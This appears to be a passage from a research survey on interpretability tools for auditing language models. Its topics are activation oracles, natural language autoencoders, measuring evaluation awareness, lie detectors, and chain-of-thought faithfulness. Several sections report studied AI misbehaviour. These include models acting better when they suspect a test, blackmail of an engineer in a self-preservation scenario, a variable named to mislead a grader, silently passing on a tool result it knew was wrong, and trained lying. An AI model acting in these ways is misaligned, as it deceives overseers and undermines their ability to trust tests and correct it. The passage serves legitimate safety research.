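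The oracle's performance also depends on how many activations it receives. When asked to explain why a model was about to change its mind, it scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. So a failure at a single token is weak evidence that the information isn't there.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question moved the scores of the oracles they trained by about 10% in either direction. For example, one version asked why the assistant had given an answer. Another asked whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern, which suggests an explanation that the oracle can repeat. In the quarrel example, a researcher could ask "Does the user want reassurance?" in several wordings, and also ask it about conversations in which the user plainly wants criticism.

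### Which answers to trust

An oracle's answers come with no indication of how reliable they are. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of giving each answer a confidence score. They used models that each had one of 20 secret words, and collected 6,000 answers per method from each of four oracles. Confidence scores are *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The AUROC measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Each cell gives the range over the four oracles.

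| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

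The confidence that the oracles wrote down was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. One oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Scoring the candidates worked best, partly because it also made the answers more accurate. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which weren't among the 20 words. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word still scored highest among the candidates, so the oracle had more information than its written answer showed.

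Auditors rarely have a list of 20 possible answers known to include the right one. Without such a list, the most reliable option is sampling the answer repeatedly and checking whether the samples agree. In a similar experiment, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. This left 19% of the cases, but 94% of those answers were right, compared with 47% before filtering. Agreement can't catch a consistent mistake, though, and could make one look very reliable. When Jakkli and colleagues asked which number a model was about to give, the oracle kept answering "10", whatever the sum was.

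### What NLA training rewards

An NLA has no question to respond to. If $z$ is its explanation of an activation $h$, and $\hat h(z)$ is what its second model rebuilds from $z$, training minimises the average squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h(z)$. Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

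Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, and a perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

Training from scratch produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude read text snippets and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both halves of the NLA on these guesses, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The first model then wrote several explanations of each activation and received a higher reward for those that the second model could turn back into the activation more accurately. A penalty kept the writing close to its original style. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

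The formula does not compare the explanation with the facts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that an explanation can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose an NLA always produced "a ship is sinking" for cake recipes and "a king is speaking" for football reports. The second model could learn both conventions and rebuild the activations well, even though every explanation would be false.

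### Starting an NLA from false guesses

Independent researchers tested how far this can go by changing the guesses in the warm start. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one from Claude's normal guesses and one from guesses that Claude had orders to make entirely false. Claude then checked how many of the claims in the NLAs' explanations were true of the text:

| Guesses used in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
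|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The final FVEs are nearly equal, but one NLA made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. In the normal NLA, the share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds while the FVE rose. So a higher FVE doesn't show that explanations have become more accurate, even within one training run. It also doesn't show that one model's explanations are more accurate than another's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had an FVE of only 0.61, but its claims were true far more often.

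This may be partly because a few true details account for most of the FVE. Even when Claude tried to make everything false, it usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which discusses that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have been related to the text in a regular way that the second model could learn.

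Training did remove merely irrelevant material. When the researchers ended every guess with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping reconstruction. These experiments used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so a larger NLA might recover better from bad guesses, but they do rule out FVE as a general measure of truth.

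*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by editing single claims. In explanations from a released NLA for the same model, replacing a specific claim with a false one made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test often misses real dependence. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the gist of an explanation.

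### Tests for known content and hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their NLAs on activations they expected to contain a particular fact, such as a user's occupation implied by the text. The explanations revealed such facts more often as training went on, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one task. A model that read the full text would do well on all these tasks, so the tasks are useful for comparing versions of an NLA but don't show that anyone needs one.

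In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed harder tests that asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. This is good evidence against pure text inversion, but the evidence depends on the model being fairly weak, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

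Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training doesn't always help. All their scores improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became less informative about the period of a book and about how Qwen had solved maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Scores on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint, which would fit the CHIVE results.

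The two halves of an NLA could also develop a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the explanations before the second model saw them. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so little of the information depends on the exact wording or the order of the points. Summarising them in two or three sentences lowered it much more, but a summary also leaves out real content.

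These tests can't detect a code made of false statements. "A ship is sinking" means the same thing after a paraphrase, so it would still work as a code for cake recipes. Dingeto trained NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content was known, and found that the reconstruction depended on false details in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto replaced the second model, which does the reconstruction, with one trained separately from that NLA, the share of coded details that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true details kept their effect. Nobody has shown that large NLAs develop codes like this, but the replacement test is a better check for them than paraphrasing.

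Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and the SAE features active on the same text, but note that the NLA's claims are usually more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history supports an explanation's mention of Korean history, but not its mention of a particular king.

### False claims and how to read around them

To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, and a smaller model checked each of the NLA's claims against the text. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about other details. Most false claims were related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

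They then looked for signs that a claim is true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Repetition was a more useful sign, since claims that also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading explanations for themes rather than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens.

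Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the false claims instead. During the last 50 training steps, they added a reward for claims that a judge could confirm from the text and a penalty for claims it could refute. This made the explanations substantially more accurate, but doing the same throughout training made them vague. In one case, the text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained for accuracy from the start described an academic event in a "likely university setting". An accuracy score should therefore come with a score for how specific the claims are, as in AObench.

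The reading rules have exceptions. In models with a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the reply than anywhere else. A reader who waited for the claim to recur could dismiss the NLA's most important finding. Repetition can also make a false claim look reliable, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and the same NLA interprets all of them. If the NLA tends to describe every upset user as wanting reassurance, that claim will recur throughout the conversation even when it is wrong.

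The more serious limit is that researchers tested these rules only on claims about the text. "The user has quarrelled with a friend" is easy to check, but "the model is trying to keep the user happy" isn't, and claims of the second kind are the reason to use an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing's judge had to ignore such claims because it had no way to check them, so their training gave no direct reason to make them more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only claims about the input, so the 64% accuracy for themes may not apply to themes in the model's supposed thinking.

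## Testing claims about states that cannot be observed

Nobody can look up what a model believes, including whether it believes it is being tested. That belief matters a lot to developers because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a model could also suspect one without writing it down. The term *evaluation awareness* covers both cases.

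### How psychologists validate a test of anxiety

Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to validate a measure when no single observation defines what it is supposed to measure. They called the unobserved quality a *construct*. The researcher tests many predictions that should hold if the measure captures the construct, and looks for results that a rival construct can't explain.

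One of their examples is a questionnaire that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn that they have failed a psychology exam. Academic ambition would explain this correlation equally well. But scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense other students think they are, and patients with an anxiety disorder have higher average scores than healthy people. Scores are almost unrelated to vocational aims, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. None of these results is decisive, but together they make anxiety the better explanation.

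The same kinds of evidence are available for a language model:

- *Compare groups.* The measure should be higher in situations where the state ought to be more common.
- *Manipulate the state.* The measure should move when the researcher does something that ought to strengthen or weaken the state.
- *Compare measures.* Other ways of measuring the state should give similar results.

A measure can be valid without perfectly separating two groups that are expected to differ. Researchers validated a scale of attitudes to the church by comparing churchgoers with other people. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a perfect separation would have been suspicious, because the two groups' attitudes should overlap.

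### Counting signs of awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated an explanation of the activation at each one. An LLM judge decided whether each explanation indicated evaluation awareness. If any did, the researchers counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness.

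The judge had to separate explanations that refer to a test of the model from those that only describe the task. For example, a mention of a "safety evaluation context" counted, but one of an Indian chemistry exam format did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 97%.

This agreement shows that the judge reads explanations correctly, not that the explanations are right about the model. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the rule gives the judge 50 chances to raise a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of explanations, and its mistakes are independent, the share of transcripts it wrongly flags is

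$$1-(1-f)^{50}$$

With $f = 3\%$, this would be 78%. The real false-alarm rate must be far lower, because the rule flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, Claude Code. That result corresponds to an $f$ of about 0.08% and is better evidence for the rule than the 97%.

### Three ways to shift the supposed belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first compared evaluations with real use, treating the 4% from Claude Code as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for the public, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

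A count of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% means little when compared with Claude Code alone. The 26% on SWE-bench is harder to dismiss, and some explanations named the benchmark.

The researchers then steered the model with a vector, computed by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matched prompt stating that the model is being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector at every layer raised measured awareness, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The six included two question-answering benchmarks where the model stated no awareness.

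Steering gives the weakest evidence of the three manipulations, because the NLA may have just described the added vector. Bazzani and Mossing inject concepts into activations specifically to check whether an NLA mentions them. The steering result therefore shows that the NLA can detect a direction related to testing, but the model may not have drawn any conclusion from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question with lettered options became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11. This result is weaker than it sounds because it counts ties as successes, awareness was low to begin with on some evaluations, and several of the differences were within noise. The researchers also left the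 system prompts unchanged, so some signs of a test may have remained.

### Where the measure fails

In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to have it replaced and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation described the situation as a constructed scenario designed to manipulate the model. Across all the blackmail transcripts, though, awareness of being tested appeared less often in NLA explanations than in the model's own text.

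Sampling explains part of this failure. If the model states its suspicion in 1% of a long response, 50 random tokens will miss the statement 60% of the time. But the explanations of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention awareness either, so sampling more tokens might not help much. The failure matters because a written suspicion is the closest thing anyone has to a label for this belief.

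An activation oracle gave a very different result on the same test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026) reports that the oracle found very high rates of unstated awareness, again with 50 random tokens and a rule that one positive answer is enough. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two measures of a construct disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which measure is wrong, or whether the construct itself is badly defined. The card gives no oracle result for ordinary conversations, so readers can't tell how many of the positive answers were false alarms.

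The NLA measure also isn't calibrated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being evaluated 20% of the time. The rate depends on how many tokens they sample. If 1% of the explanations in every transcript mention a test, sampling 50 tokens flags 39% of transcripts and sampling 200 flags 87%. They therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. Comparing two models is riskier, because each needs its own NLA and one NLA may be more likely to mention tests.

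A low rate is also weak evidence that awareness is absent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether written explanations of activations reveal that a hint caused a model's answer. A simple probe could find this information in the activations, but the explanations contained hardly any of it.

An easier measure is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the model may notice clues when it rereads the whole transcript that it missed while writing, and because it may not answer honestly. Both reasons are sensible, but an NLA is also a language model, and they acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. Running both measures on the same transcripts would have been useful.

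### What else would predict the same shifts

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but argue that none of the three manipulations shows that this state is a belief. A state that represents how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would shift in the same direction each time. New comparisons could separate the two accounts:

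| Comparison | If the model believes it is in a test | If the state only reflects test-like wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and real use | Higher on evaluations | Higher on evaluations | Higher on most evaluations |
| Adding the testing vector | Rises | Rises | Rose |
| More realistic prompts | Falls | Falls | Fell or stayed the same |
| A real user pastes in an exam question | Stays low | Rises | No separate result |
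| A casual prompt contains a subtle sign that the situation is fake | Rises | Stays low | No separate result |

For the last comparison, a researcher could write an ordinary request that mentions an impossible date or a company that can't exist. A model would have to put these details together to suspect a test, and no single phrase would sound like a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues controlled for one rival account. They included real user traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards, which looks a lot like a safety test. Measured awareness was low there too, so alarming content alone doesn't explain the results. But both of the Claude Code transcripts flagged for awareness were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA was probably responding to the topic, as the rival account predicts.

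### A false statement is not yet a lie

Researchers who build deception detectors have the same problem, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. They describe several ways a statement can be false without being strategically deceptive.

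A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door open, with no idea of what its owner will think.

A model's false answer may also be fiction. One benchmark prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the President asks it whether classified documents are still secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would.

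When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which is some evidence that the original prompt had changed what Gemini believed about its identity.

A model's output sometimes reveals that a wrong answer was deliberate. One prompt required Gemma 3 27B to answer a biology question with a single letter and warned that the correct answer would help the user build a weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that the error was deliberate. This was probably a refusal within the required format.

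Many researchers therefore study lies instead, where a *lie* is a statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its aim. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the labelling rule for one dataset in Liars' Bench, a large collection of honest and dishonest replies from open models. A reply counts as a lie if the model was prompted to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answers correctly. This rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that the model's belief stays the same from one prompt to the next, which the Qwen example shows may not be true.

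The model's written reasoning can provide a clearer label when it includes an intention to deceive. But if researchers rely only on written reasoning, they will label as honest any deception the reasoning doesn't mention, and a detector that recognises only the deception it does mention will look perfect.

Interpretability tools don't remove the ambiguity about a model's internal states. In one audit, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method supported part of this account by showing that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool.

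### Lies and honest denials in the same words

A detector may respond to how a lie is worded. In part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point out that 125 of the 139 lies told by Llama-3.3-70B in this dataset are denials of knowledge. A rule that uses no activations and only checks whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916.

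To control for wording, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They tested directions made by subtracting a model's average activations in honest roles from those in deceptive roles. On Llama and Qwen, none of their three main directions ranked the lies above the honest denials better than random directions. On Gemma the best result was borderline, and on Mistral one direction did better.

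They also built a direction for knowledge. They asked questions the models could answer and questions nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial of knowing the answer after every question. The difference in activations separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. But the two groups of questions also differed in their text, and a program given only that text classified them correctly 95% of the time.

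Another of their controls would be useful more widely. When researchers have trained a model to lie, they can run the original model on the same transcripts. If a detector flags the lies just as well from the original model's activations, it is reacting to the text. This control needs a model that learned to lie in training, so it doesn't transfer directly to evaluation awareness.

### Detecting lies that models learned in training

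Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it believes the truth. It may have come to believe the false statement, or only learned when to produce it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models built to hide something and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For example, an earlier model that was meant to believe its user was female still treated the user as male 23% of the time.

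Researchers trained 13 new models whose written reasoning mentions a hidden belief while their replies deny it. To check that the belief extended beyond the training examples, they asked the models with a hidden belief about gender to translate English sentences into languages such as French, where "I went" can reveal the speaker's gender. On such questions, the models based on Qwen 3.5 showed the trained belief 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 showed it 78% of the time.

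Existing detectors did badly on these models. The scores below are *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies identified as honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies told because of a prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
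| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The cause of the drop differs between detectors. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same gender secret, the first and third detectors were still close to chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on these prompted lies, which suggests that training hurt it. Poor thresholds also account for some of the loss. The probe on the reply had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it still ranked many of them above honest replies.

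A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82. But the test favoured this judge, because the researchers had also used written reasoning to verify the beliefs and had removed any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. They also acknowledge a deeper circularity, which is that proving a model believes something it denies requires someone to detect the lie in at least one setting. The test set therefore can't include lies that nobody knows how to detect, which are the ones developers worry about most.

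Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They still think detectors could help as one of several auditing tools, because even a signal that only correlates with lying might help an investigator find the right transcript.

### How system cards use this evidence

Anthropic has used interpretability to study evaluation awareness in its system cards since 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it compared SAE features at different stages of training and found a large increase in evaluation awareness on its alignment tests. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it suppressed vectors related to this awareness and measured how each model's behaviour changed.

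The Opus 4.6 experiment used four such vectors and random controls built from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing one vector, which contrasts a test with a conversation, reduced the model's stated awareness and moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

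Anthropic gives two readings of this result. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or its suspicion that it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, that it shouldn't be very hard to test which is right. One way would be to compare how often the unsteered model refuses real attempts at misuse with how often it refuses closely matched tests. If the rates are equal, awareness of being tested isn't inflating the test results.

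On the blackmail test and two similar ones, misbehaviour stayed near zero even with the vectors suppressed. On the blackmail test, suppression reduced the rate of unstated awareness, as measured by the activation oracle, but the rate remained fairly high. The experiment therefore shows only that the model still behaved well when it was less aware of being tested. It doesn't show that the model's good behaviour is independent of recognising the test.

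Later audits relied on these tools more heavily. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes automated monitoring of training transcripts with SAE features for deception, evaluation awareness and other concepts. In one training task, the model used a macro although it had to avoid them, and added a variable named `No_macro_used=True`. NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though its name is suspicious even without the NLA. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Such cases would be harder to find by reading transcripts, and they are harder to verify.

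Public versions sometimes omit the hedges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading their rates as absolute estimates, but Anthropic writes in its summary that NLAs indicate Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" in SWE-bench Verified. It would be more accurate to write that at least one of 50 explanations mentioned an evaluation in 26% of SWE-bench transcripts, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations.

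## Explaining long reasoning and agent runs

Most of the tests so far check explanations of one reply to a fixed prompt. But many models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and an agent may take hundreds of actions. In both cases, the model's early output becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Suppose an agent tidying a project reads in a note at step 4 that a folder is obsolete, then deletes the folder at step 60. A researcher who studies only step 60 will find a reasonable action and miss the note that led to it.

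A recorded run is only one sample of what the model might have done. An agent that deleted a folder might, on another run, have looked inside it first. A reader who picks out a step that seems decisive can't tell from the transcript whether the run would have ended differently without it. To find out, researchers go back to that point and run the rest again many times.

### Resampling the rest of the reasoning

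Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) did this with DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They used ten hard maths problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first heads towards 20, because the number has five base-16 digits and each takes four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero isn't counted.

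To measure how much one sentence matters, they follow four steps:

1. *Cut.* Keep the reasoning up to the sentence and delete the rest.
2. *Resample.* Have the model write 100 new continuations from just before the sentence, and 100 more from just after it.
3. *Filter.* In the first set, keep only continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. *Compare.* Calculate the KL divergence between the final answers in the two sets.

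If $A$ is the final answer and $S$ is the sentence, the importance of $S$ is

$$D\big(p(A \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(A \mid S \text{ kept})\big)$$

Suppose the sentence is "Let me convert it to decimal to check." With this sentence, 80% of continuations answer 19 and 20% answer 20. With a different sentence in its place, 40% answer 19 and 60% answer 20. The importance is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38$$

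If replacing a sentence changed the split from 80–20 to 78–22, its importance would be about 0.001. That is too small to distinguish from sampling noise, which alone gives about 0.01 on average with two possible answers and 100 continuations in each set. Because the score is a KL divergence, it also doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt.

An older test takes less compute. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and checked whether the answer had stopped changing. If it had, the remaining reasoning was probably *post hoc*, meaning that the model wrote it after settling on a conclusion.

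When Bogdan and colleagues tried a version of this test, calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or went back on an earlier step. Both results make sense. The calculation produces the answer, but it nearly always follows once the model has planned to convert the number to decimal, so resampling attributes the effect to the plan.

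As a check, they blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the later sentences changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. Blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects, so the two shouldn't agree completely. Still, this is weak support from a small set of maths problems.

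### Ideas that come back

A sentence can get a low score because the model writes the same idea again later. Models also often recover from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models, for example by inserting a false mathematical fact or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after an expression of doubt such as "wait". Early edits did more damage than late ones.

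Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Thought Branches* by resampling repeatedly. In each new continuation, they find the sentence most similar to the one they removed. If it is similar enough, they cut the text there and resample again. The number of rounds before the removed sentence's idea stops returning is its *resilience*. Their revised importance score uses the same formula as before, but the first set includes only continuations in which the idea never returns.

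They applied this to a version of the blackmail test from the last section, using 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. The models often wrote sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like a motive. On the original score, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. On the revised score, plans for how to act stood out, while statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

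Plans score high partly by construction, since a trace that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle can hardly end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, but it applies only to the written statements. The company's plan to wipe the model is still in the prompt, so the model could act to preserve itself without writing down that motive. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation matters to these models.

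They also found that the effect of replacement text depends on whether a person or the model writes it. Inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as "But wait, is this really the right approach?", barely changed the blackmail rate. Resampling until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning had much larger effects, and in some cases blackmail disappeared. The model's own sentences may have been more specific, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, a handwritten edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't affect the model's behavior.

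### Can the written reasoning serve as the explanation?

A model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, looks like an explanation of its answer, and many researchers use it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on the subject. About 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depend on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. They argue that the account is true only if the written steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, and no important cause is missing. They also ask for sound logic, though less strictly, because the model may really have reasoned badly.

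The experiments with planted hints in an earlier section showed that a model can leave an important cause out of its reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found signs of the same problem without planting anything. They gave 4,834 pairs of reversed questions to 15 models and a baseline. Giving the same yes-or-no answer to both questions in a pair is a contradiction.

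For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses, and in one of them it correctly explained that the places are in different hemispheres. When they reversed the question, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 responses, and one response argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places so far apart.

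Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On questions of that type, the model's answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

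The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All three models are more than a year old. When the researchers sampled many more responses from the models with lower rates, an average of 76% of the pairs still counted as unfaithful. They can't rule out that the wording changes which facts a model recalls, in which case each piece of reasoning could be genuine.

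A researcher can test a model's stated reasons without a reference answer by using two prompts whose answers can't both be right. For example, the prompts could describe the same quarrel between two friends, each from a different friend's side. If the model tells each friend that they were in the right, and gives a different principle each time, the stated principles probably aren't the real reason for its answers.

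Another approach measures inside the model how far an answer depends on the reasoning text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, run a model with and without written reasoning. At one layer, they replace the activations of the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning. They then measure the fall in the log-probability of the reference answer, $\Delta_{\text{CoT}}$. As a control, they do the same with an equal number of random tokens from outside the reasoning, which gives $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. Their *CoT Mediation Index* is

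$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CoT}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{CoT}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

If the two falls are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.5. They set the index to zero when both falls are tiny.

On a set of yes/no questions, the index averaged 0.082 over all layers for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. The averages are low partly because the effect is usually concentrated in a few layers. A zero at one layer doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because the model may already have copied the information to other tokens. The index can also be zero if the control tokens, which may include the question, matter as much as the reasoning. For an open-ended reply, a researcher would need a substitute for the reference answer, such as a stored response.

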